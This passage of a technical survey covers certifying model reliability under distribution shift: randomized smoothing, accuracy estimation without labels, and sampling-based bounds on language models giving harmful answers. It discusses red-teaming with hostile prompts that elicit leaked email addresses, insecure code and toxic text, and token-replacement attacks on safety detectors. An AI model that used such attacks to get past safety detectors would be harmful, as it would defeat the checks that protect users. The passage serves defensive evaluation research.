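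Lehmann and colleagues also found that overconfidence was worse in models made for satellite images. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On two datasets where every network received ordinary colour images, the error on clean images was about 0.02 for both the specialized networks and those with general-purpose pretraining. Under the third level of cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the specialized networks and 0.25 for the others. Adjusting the temperature on clean data didn't fix the problem. Comparing satellite models by cross-entropy loss could therefore give a different answer from comparing them by error rate, even if every model was well calibrated on clean images.

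### Estimates from unlabelled data

After a model is deployed at a new site, the evaluator usually has many inputs from that site but few labels. Several methods for estimating accuracy use only these inputs. Estimating accuracy this way is easier than bounding the worst case, because the shift has already happened and the evaluator can see part of it.

One method replaces accuracy with *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line. The evaluator measures agreement on the old and new inputs, fits a and b, and applies them to each model's accuracy on the old data. If the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should have about 80% on the new.

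The method needs at least three models whose errors differ, which is hard to arrange when they all start from the same pretrained network. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested ways to make them differ enough by fine-tuning many copies of CLIP and of the language models GPT-2 and OPT. Giving each copy a different random final layer worked reliably. Changing the order of the training data or training on random subsets did not, because the copies still agreed too often on the shifted data. For question answering on Amazon reviews, the estimates had an average error of 6.3% of the true score with random final layers, 10.3% with different data orders and 16.2% with different subsets.

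Agreement alone can't make the estimate reliable on Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a line. But agreement doesn't follow a line there either, so the evaluator can tell without labels that the estimate may be unreliable. To measure agreement, a customer who can't fine-tune copies of a model would have to find other models for the same task.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a second foundation model as a substitute for the missing labels. Their method, FRAP, works in four steps:

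1. Run the model under test and CLIP on the new images.
2. Adjust CLIP's temperature until its predicted probabilities are as close as possible to those of the tested model, because CLIP's raw scores are nearly the same for every class.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, with more weight on the more confident model.
4. Score how well the tested model's prediction matches this average, and count scores below a threshold as errors. The threshold comes from labelled data from the original distribution.

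In tests that included FMoW, FRAP's estimated error rate was off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method, and FRAP was the most accurate method on only 6 of 18 test sets. Its average error is about twice the gap between CLIP WiSE-FT and DenseNet ERM on the later satellite images. The estimates could still rank models correctly if they were wrong by similar amounts for every model, but CLIP would not provide an independent estimate for a network made from its own weights.

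Methods of this kind tend to fail on the shifts that worst-case subgroup evaluation is meant to address. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of many such predictors, found that they failed on datasets where the subgroups involve a strong misleading correlation, such as between birds and backgrounds. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, and its predictions then give no sign of the mistake. The predictors did better when the subgroups were the seven categories of the PACS image dataset, where the average rank correlation between predicted and true performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

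Some monitors detect harm without estimating its size. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose an alarm called CALD for TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small set of labelled examples. If the new data resemble the old, these two aims conflict and the loss on the labelled examples stays high, so an unusually low loss suggests a shift. On 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as the methods it was compared with, and it was less prone to false alarms when a shift was harmless.

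With K calibration runs on unshifted data and a chosen level of 5%, its false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for K = 99, provided that the settings are fixed in advance. The guarantee that the alarm will detect a shift is much weaker. It covers only very severe shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it.

An evaluator who knows what will change can avoid much of this guesswork by reproducing the change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduces changes in both the population and how a site records its data, which generally gave better performance estimates than reproducing either change alone. For example, a second hospital may have older patients and a different laboratory format than the first. Reweighting the first hospital's records can account only for the difference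 in patients.

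## Can a frozen model be made certifiable by adding noise to its inputs?

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still run it on random noisy copies of an input and base the answer on the outputs. The resulting system can have a proven robustness guarantee even if the network inside it is too large to analyse.

Researchers developed the method to defend against *adversarial examples*, inputs an attacker has altered very slightly to cause an error. Ordinary image classifiers often have almost no accuracy under such attacks.

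### A majority vote over noisy copies

The method is called *randomized smoothing*, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. From any classifier f they build a smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, and returns the class that f gives most often. If that class has probability p, and p is above one half, then g returns the same class for every input within a distance of

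$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from x, where Φ⁻¹ is again the probit function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Distance here is the length of the change as a vector, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The proof looks for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face. Moving the image by a vector u moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by u. The evaluator knows only that f gives the top class on a share p of the old cloud. Among all classifiers with that property, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to u, and its share of votes in the new cloud is

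$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert u\rVert/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, moving the image by 0.5 can cut the vote from 90% to 61%, and moving it by 0.64 can cut it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Since a classifier whose vote falls this fast could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The argument uses no fact about f other than p, so it works for a network of any size.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower Clopper-Pearson bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, to 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, even if every copy gets the same answer. A much larger radius therefore needs more noise, which hides more of the image.

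The usual metric is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0, using a ResNet-50 they had trained on noisy images.

### Putting a denoiser in front

That training was necessary because ordinary classifiers are not trained on images this noisy. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a standard ImageNet picture has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. The theorem still holds for an ordinary classifier, but p is usually too low to certify anything.

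Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) reported in *Denoised Smoothing* that a smoothed ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. To improve this, they placed a denoising network D in front of the frozen classifier f, so that each vote came from f(D(x + ε)). The theorem applies to this combination as it does to any other function.

Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser so that the frozen classifier gave the same answer as on the clean image. This gave higher certified accuracy than training it to reproduce the image as closely as possible, although the denoised images contained strange artefacts. The method requires gradients from the classifier, so for models with hidden weights they used other public classifiers as stand-ins. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 33% with access to the weights and 31% without it, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained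 with noise.

They also tried the method on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and the denoisers improved certified accuracy on all four. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image. At their noise level of 0.25, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 0.37 with 99.9% confidence.

Each of these denoisers worked for one noise level and needed its own training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that has learned to remove noise of any strength. They found the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matched σ, ran the denoiser once, and passed the result to BEiT, a classifier with 305 million weights. They did not train either network further. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57%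 for the best earlier system of any kind.

Running the diffusion model for all its steps, as image generators normally do, gave sharper pictures but worse classification. Each step adds new random noise, and the model fills in details that weren't in the original, sometimes turning the subject into something else. Carlini and colleagues suspect that these added details also explain their weaker results under heavy noise. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best network trained for the purpose.

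### Results since 2022

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised image still differs from the clean one by σ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate. This difference is a distribution shift for the classifier, and it grows with σ. They fine-tuned a smaller version of BEiT on denoised images, choosing the noise to maximize the classifier's loss. Certified accuracy at 0.5 was 62% with frozen weights, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 74% after fine-tuning on denoised images with the loss-maximizing noise. They tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

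DensePure, another method from 2022, keeps the classifier frozen, denoises each noisy copy several times, and then takes a vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that going from one vote to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on clean images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that DensePure was still the best system it compared on ImageNet. The paper's own system, GENELLIPS, is much faster because it needs no noisy copies. But it fine-tunes the pretrained network and only estimates how sensitive that network is near each image, so its radii aren't proven.

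| ImageNet system | Year | Classifier weights | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 2019 | Trained for smoothing | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 with a custom denoiser | 2020 | Frozen | 33% | 14% | – |
| BEiT with a diffusion denoiser | 2022 | Frozen | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure | 2022 | Frozen | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| BEiT tuned on hard denoised images | 2025 | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 40% |
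| GENELLIPS | 2026 | Fine-tuned | – | 45.7% | 31.1% |

Frozen classifiers can therefore achieve strong results, and one has the highest figures in the table at radii of 1.0 and 2.0. Purpose-built networks haven't clearly overtaken this approach. A new design in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certifies 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 38.1% for Carlini and colleagues' frozen pair. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the pair's classifier, BEiT, is a large network with extensive pretraining.

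The rows of such tables can also mislead, because researchers usually report the result from the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% comes from σ = 0.25, which can't certify a radius of 1.0 with their 10,000 copies. Their 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 comes from σ = 1.0, which gives only 50.0% at a radius of 0.5. A user has to pick one noise level, so they can't get both results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image, with modest extra computation.

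### From single images to a shifted distribution

These certificates cover one image at a time and assume that no image changes by more than a fixed amount. A real distribution shift may leave most images unchanged and alter others a lot. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses smoothing to bound accuracy for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, which limits only the average change.

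Their system makes one random alteration to each input and classifies the result, without a vote. Let A(P) be its average accuracy on the distribution P. If a shift to Q leaves the labels alone and moves the inputs by an average distance of at most ρ, then

$$\big|A(Q)-A(P)\big|\le\psi(\rho).$$

The function ψ limits how far apart the random alterations of two inputs can be, measured by *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. For Gaussian noise, ψ(ρ) = 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1. The proof takes three steps:

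1. Pair each original input with the shifted input it turns into. The two have the same label, and the average distance within pairs is at most ρ.
2. Within a pair, the chance of a correct answer can differ by no more than the total variation between the two sets of altered copies, which is at most ψ of the distance.
3. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over all the pairs is at most ψ of the average distance.

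The Wasserstein certificates based on smoothness constants needed a limit on the network's own sensitivity. Here the noise provides the smoothness, so the bound holds for the error rate of any network.

The alteration can also be a change in colour, brightness or saturation. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by separate powers of two, rescale the image, and measure distance by the length of the vector of exponents. With Gaussian noise of σ = 10 on the exponents, a shift that doubles the red in every image can lower accuracy by at most 4.0 points. For changes in brightness and saturation, they draw the two exponents uniformly between 0 and a, and accuracy can fall by at most ρ/a.

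Hue gives the cleanest result. The system rotates all the hues in an image by a random angle anywhere on the colour wheel, so an image and a hue-shifted version of it produce exactly the same set of altered copies, and ψ is zero. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and blanking the other two does the same for colour shifts, with a certified accuracy of 87.1%. The evaluator no longer has to guess the radius for either kind of change.

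Kumar and colleagues compute certificates from 100,000 samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples presumably reuse images with new alterations. If so, the samples aren't independent, and a safe confidence margin on such figures is closer to 1 point than to the 0.3 points that 100,000 independent samples would give.

The theorem holds regardless of how the model was trained, but the experiments don't show that the method works well for a frozen model. Kumar and colleagues trained their ResNet-110 networks on images with the same kind of random alteration, and certified accuracy generally rose with the amount of alteration. The 87.9% figure comes from a network trained with hue rotations over the full circle. For pixel noise, they used the noise-trained networks that Cohen and colleagues had released.

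A denoiser could remove the need for such training when the alteration is pixel noise, because the theorem can treat the denoiser and classifier as a single model. Carlini and colleagues report that a vision transformer they did not retrain was 84.9% accurate when it classified one denoised copy of each CIFAR-10 image, with noise of σ = 0.25. Ignoring sampling error, Kumar and colleagues' bound then guarantees an accuracy of at least 69% when images move by 0.1 on average. But darkening every pixel value by one of its 255 levels moves an image by 0.22, which lowers the guarantee to 51%. Nobody would notice that change, and the true loss of accuracy would probably be tiny. Pixel noise suits sparse or very faint changes, and the evaluator needs a different kind of noise for each of the other kinds of shift.

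### The price of the guarantee

The most obvious drawback is computation time. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report about 3 minutes per image for plain smoothing, 26 for Carlini and colleagues' method and 36 for DensePure. *RRISE* (2026) still describes sampling noisy copies as an obstacle when answers must be fast, although newer procedures stop early or use fewer copies for easy images.

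Answering takes less computation than certifying. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. With 100 copies, customers who pay per query would pay 100 times as much per answer. Kumar and colleagues' system needs only one query per answer and takes about 25 seconds to certify a whole distribution, but it guarantees only the average accuracy, not the answer for any particular image.

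Noise also lowers accuracy on images that have not been attacked. BEiT alone classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly. In Carlini and colleagues' system, its accuracy falls to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

In return, the user gets protection against small changes. A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values to change by 8 levels each. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by a single level exceeds that radius, at 1.52. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that theory forces the certified radii to be small when the limit applies to each pixel separately and all of them can change at once. None of these certificates covers changes in the data such as older patients, new kinds of building or answers that have gone out of date.

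The guarantee also applies only to the whole smoothed system. Salman and colleagues state that their method makes the combination of denoiser and classifier robust, "not the old pretrained classifier". A hospital that certifies the combination but then sends scans straight to the classifier to save time has no guarantee, because the classifier is as fragile as before.

The smoothed system is a fixed model, so an evaluator can apply the earlier subgroup methods to it. The loss is 1 for each image that the system fails to classify correctly with the required radius, and 0 otherwise. Carlini and colleagues' system has an average loss of 28.9% at a radius of 0.5. The average loss on some half of the images could therefore be as high as 57.8% (the limit e/α, with e = 28.9% and α = 1/2). A regression of the loss on core attributes could show whether any recognizable group comes close to that.

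## How are language models certified from samples of their answers?

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes and always gives the same answer to the same image. A language model writes free text, and usually picks each *token* (a word or word fragment) at random according to its computed probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another. The evaluator needs a rule for deciding which answers are bad, and has to allow for chance in the answers as well as in the choice of prompts. Prompts also don't divide naturally into subgroups, as hospital patients do by age and ward, and many models are available only through an interface that returns text.

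Most certificates for language models concern the probability of a bad answer over a stated distribution of prompts. Let D be that distribution, and let H(x, y) be 1 if the answer y to the prompt x is bad and 0 otherwise. The certified quantity is

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(x)}\big[H(x,y)=1\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\big],$$

where M(x) is the model's distribution of answers to x, and p(x) is the probability of a bad answer to that one prompt. The function H is called the *judge*, and it can be a person, a keyword search or another language model. D could be last month's questions from a company's customers or a collection of hostile prompts, and p may be tiny for one and large for the other.

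### Counting failures over random prompts

The judge's verdict is a 0-1 loss, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies unchanged:

1. Draw n prompts independently from D.
2. Get one answer to each, using the same settings as in deployment.
3. Count the answers that the judge rejects.
4. Compute the bound on p from that count.

The evaluator needs only the text of the answers, which an interface provides. Extra answers to the same prompt don't count as extra trials, so ten good answers to each of 300 prompts certify a failure rate of at most about 1%, the same as one good answer to each.

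Defining D precisely enough to sample from it is often the harder part. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. In one example, the program uses a medical database with over 100,000 entries and about 4 million links between them. It picks a random drug, a disease that the drug treats and a disease for which it is dangerous, and inserts the two diseases into a template that asks for a suitable drug. Each run produces one prompt, one answer and one verdict, and Lumos computes the bound after n runs. A program can also test whether answers change when only the gender of the person in the prompt changes, or whether every answer in a long conversation is safe.

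To keep the runs independent and identically distributed, Lumos starts each one from the same state with fresh random numbers. It also requires that judges and other outside tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. This rules out a judge that caches earlier verdicts or one that its provider updates partway through.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, they certified with high confidence that it gives incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time. With a two-sided 95% interval, 36 scenes are enough to establish a lower limit this high if the model fails on all of them. Certifying that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 scenes with no failures, so showing that a model is bad often takes fewer scenes than showing that it is good.

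### Bounding the probability of a bad answer to one prompt

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that sampling gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments, because methods that analyse the weights don't scale to such models. But for short answers, an evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can get stronger guarantees. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the evaluator can add up the probabilities of known good answers, and of known bad ones, without sampling.

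*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds p(x) by searching through possible answers, starting with an empty one. At each step, it takes the most probable answer on its list. If that answer is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token and adds each possible continuation to the list. If it is finished, the judge classifies it. At any point, p(x) is at least the total probability of the bad answers found so far and at most one minus the total probability of the good ones. The search stops when everything left on the list has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches that tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

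In a small worked example of BEAVER, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a directory, and the judge rejects commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found harmless commands with a total probability of 58% and a destructive one with a probability of 9%. It hasn't classified the remaining 33%, so the probability of a bad answer lies between 9% and 42%. These bounds have no confidence level because they don't depend on a sample.

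BEAVER calls a prompt *risky* if it can prove that a bad answer has a probability above 10%, *safe* if it can prove that the probability is at most 10%, and *open* otherwise. To say something about a whole distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from each of three collections of hostile prompts. They then computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of prompts that BEAVER would call risky. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on leaking real email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. The table gives the number of risky prompts out of 300, followed by the lower end of the 95% interval:

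| Model | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45%) | 103 (29%) | 54 (14%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (43%) | 117 (33%) | 281 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48%) | 120 (34%) | 262 (83%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (47%) | 97 (27%) | 93 (26%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (45%) | 155 (46%) | 279 (90%) |

The paper's introduction states that at least 42% of the hostile contexts are risky for every model on every task. The results support this only for leaked addresses, since the lower limit for Qwen3-4B on toxic text is 14%.

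The upper ends of these intervals are valid limits on the risky share only when BEAVER classifies every prompt. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the interval runs from 14% to 23%, but BEAVER left 104 of the 300 prompts undecided, and any of them could be risky. The valid upper limit comes from the 142 prompts that BEAVER proved safe. They show that at least about 42% of the distribution is safe, so up to 58% of it could be risky. On leaked addresses, BEAVER classified all 300 prompts for this model, so both ends of the interval from 45% to 57% are valid.

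The same results also bound p itself. For leaked addresses, BEAVER's upper limits on p(x) for Qwen3-4B average 48.7% over the 300 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value, adds 7.1 points to account for the random choice of prompts. So p is at most 55.8%, with 95% confidence. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos for a similar purpose, and certified with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses on a distribution of hostile prompts.

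### How much does exact search gain over sampling?

Wadhwa and colleagues report that, on toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. But the sampling method had to meet the same standard of certainty. It drew random answers and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, which is slow when a model can phrase the same toxic remark in thousands of ways.

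An evaluator who accepts a small probability of error can use fewer runs of the model. If five out of ten random answers are toxic, the evaluator can rule out a rate of 10% or less with 99.8% confidence. Ten answers of up to 32 tokens take at most 320 runs, compared with BEAVER's average of 538 on this task. BEAVER's main advantage is therefore that its result for each prompt is certain and repeatable.

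That certainty is limited to short answers. The experiments stopped the model after 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible answers grows quickly with length. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and toxic text, but running many prompts at once took less than 25 minutes for all 300. Lowering the tolerance resolves more prompts but takes longer. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of unresolved prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100. The guarantee also holds only if the user samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and an interface that returns only text doesn't reveal them.

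When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, its output is too long for a complete search. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER only on the final answers. They looked for safe chains that led to risky answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the code task, 80 of the 164 chains containing acceptable code led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky. In the cases they inspected, the mismatch arose because the code in the chain stopped just before the line where the weakness usually occurs, while the answer included that line.

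### Harmful answers too rare to sample

Well-trained models may give a harmful answer to a particular prompt so rarely that no sample of practical size will contain one. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones. Their method concentrates on fairly probable answers whose representations inside the network resemble those of known harmful answers. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, and the total is a lower bound on p(x). If the search goes in the wrong direction, the bound is weaker but still valid.

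They compared this with ordinary sampling on single prompts, allowing each method about 1,000 tokens:

| Model | Harmful answers in the sample | 95% upper limit from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | None | 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens allow only about ten answers from Phi-4 and about 70 from Llama. For Llama, the two limits differ by a factor of about 80,000. Even the lower limit matters for a popular service, because if users sent that prompt 10 million times, the model would give about six harmful answers on average, and possibly many more.

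The bound for Phi-4 is too small to matter in practice. It shows only that a harmful answer is possible under the settings tested, where the model chose only among its 20 most probable tokens at each step. Without such a cut-off, a language model gives every text some probability, so the evaluator would already know that p(x) isn't zero. In these tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of a few listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one could also count as harmful.

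A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, aiming to give both the same computing budget. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, their version proved 20 prompts risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER. The test favoured BEAVER to some extent, because it used a risk threshold of 10% and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer bad answers.

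### Changing words in a prompt

Randomized smoothing also works on text if the noise hides or replaces tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use it in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* to certify a *safety detector*, a language model that decides whether a prompt is harmful. They make many copies of the prompt x, hide each token with probability β, and measure the share g(x) of copies that the detector flags. The smoothed detector treats the prompt as harmful if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

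Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. If the noise happens to hide all d of them, which has probability β^d, nothing distinguishes the altered prompt from the original. In the worst case, the detector never flags the altered prompt in any other situation, so

$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-\big(1-\beta^{d}\big).$$

With β = 0.1, replacing a single token can reduce the share of copies the detector flags from 100% to 10%, and replacing two can reduce it to 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold τ at 0.0046%, so the system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags as few as about one copy in 22,000. Even then, no certificate can cover more than four replaced tokens at β = 0.1, because 0.1⁵ is below τ. At β = 0.25 the limit is seven.

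To measure shares this close to 100%, they used a 99% Clopper-Pearson bound and a million noisy copies of each of their 50 harmful prompts, or 50 million copies in total. With only 10,000 copies of each prompt, the certificate at β = 0.1 couldn't cover more than three tokens, even if the detector flagged every copy.

A detector based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of about two replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. This is close to the useful maximum, because the researchers' annotation found that changing about three tokens on average removes the harmful meaning from these short requests, leaving the detector no reason to flag them. In a different test, the researchers left the first ten tokens unchanged and applied stronger noise to the rest of the prompt and some added padding. In that test, a detector based on Llama-3-8B was certified against an average of 6.6 tokens.

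These results depend on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 10% in a smaller test, the average certified number of tokens fell to zero. But a detector that acts on one flag in 22,000 noisy copies will block many harmless requests unless it almost never flags copies of them. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, and they say that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

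The certificate covers the detector's decision, not the answers of the model it protects. Certifying the answers is harder, as the same formula shows. If g(x) is instead the share of noisy copies that get a safe answer, then at β = 0.1 the guarantee after one replaced token is at most 10%. That is enough for a detector, whose threshold is even lower, but too weak to justify deploying a model. The certificate also doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens.

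### When deployment concentrates on some prompts

A certificate over D says little about users who ask mostly one kind of question. Suppose that a model gives no bad answers to 300 random prompts, so that p is below 0.99% with 95% confidence. In deployment, the prompts may come mainly from some part of D that the evaluator can't identify in advance. If that part makes up at least a share α of D, the e/α limit gives

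$$p_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\frac{1-\delta^{1/n}}{\alpha}=\frac{0.99\%}{0.1}=9.9\%\qquad\text{for }\alpha=0.1,\;n=300,\;\delta=0.05 .$$

For parts as small as 1% of D, the bound is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 1% for any tenth of D takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

Naming the subgroups barely improves on the crude limit of 9.9%, which applies to any subgroup that makes up a tenth of the prompts. If the prompts fall into ten equally common topics, with 30 sampled prompts on each, the evaluator can put the failure rate of a topic with no observed failures below 9.5%.

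The crude limit rises quickly once there are failures. Six bad answers in 300 give an upper limit of 3.9% on the average failure rate and 39% on the rate for the worst tenth. It then matters whether the six failures concern the same subject.

### Uneven performance across subjects

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) show in *The Flaw of Averages* that uneven performance can mislead even on an ordinary benchmark. They studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. They group questions by the model's behaviour because benchmarks seldom come with a complete list of subjects. Two questions count as similar if the model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers, and a standard clustering algorithm then divides the questions into 2 to 20 groups.

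Their measure, HARMONY, describes how evenly a model performs over these groups. If group i contains a share w_i of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is a_i, compared with an average of ā, then

$$m_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{b}\Big)^2\right),\qquad \text{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}m_i\log m_i ,$$

where the m_i add up to 1, k is the number of groups, and b reflects the typical spread of the accuracies. A group far from the average gets almost no weight, which lowers the score. HARMONY is 1 when all groups have the same size and the same accuracy.

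The scores varied widely between benchmarks. To see whether a low score matters, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were very similar to others, so that no subject dominated. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but it shifted substantially and often significantly on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. A model's published score on PubMedQA therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark's makers included.

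HARMONY can show that an average is unrepresentative, but it doesn't measure the worst case. The earlier five-group classifier, with error rates from 2% to 30%, has a HARMONY of 0.73. If each error rate moves halfway towards the average, the worst group's rate drops to 20.2%, but HARMONY stays at 0.73 because b shrinks in proportion. HARMONY also doesn't distinguish subjects on which the model is unusually good from those on which it is unusually bad.

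The worst-case subpopulation performance W_α would answer the question directly. The evaluator could use either the subject group or the prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, as the core attribute Z, and the judge's verdict as the loss. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that grouping questions by their embeddings gave similar results to grouping them by the model's probabilities, so the evaluator could also do this with only interface access to the model. The main obstacle is that six bad answers in 300 provide very little data for the regression of the verdicts on Z, which would probably miss a weak subject.

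### Errors by automatic judges

All these bounds count the answers that the judge rejects, which may not be the answers that are actually bad. Let q be the probability that the judge rejects an answer, and r the probability that its verdict is wrong, both over the same prompts and answers. The true rate of bad answers then satisfies

$$p\le q+r .$$

If the judge rejects none of 300 answers and is wrong at most 5% of the time, p can be as high as 6%, with 1 point from the limited sample and 5 from the judge's possible errors. Ten times as many prompts would cut the first part to 0.1 points but leave the second unchanged. For the worst tenth of the prompts, the bound rises to 60%, since the judge's mistakes could all fall on that tenth. People can avoid the judge's errors by reading the 300 answers themselves. An automatic judge is most useful for samples of many thousands, where its errors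 account for most of the bound.

If the evaluator uses an existing judge model without changing it, people can label a random sample of its verdicts, and the Clopper-Pearson bound then limits r. But developers often fine-tune a judge to their own safety rules and may have too few labelled examples to set some aside for testing. The judge's error on its training examples is an unreliable estimate because it may have memorized them.

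Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, address this case with *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which add a penalty for how much the judge could have memorized. They measure this by the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. A change that fits into 80 bits can't store the answers to thousands of examples. If the judge has a training error of r̂ on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − β,

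$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}\;\le\;\frac{B\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n},$$

where B is slightly more than the number of bits. The left side grows as r rises above r̂, so the inequality sets an upper limit on r.

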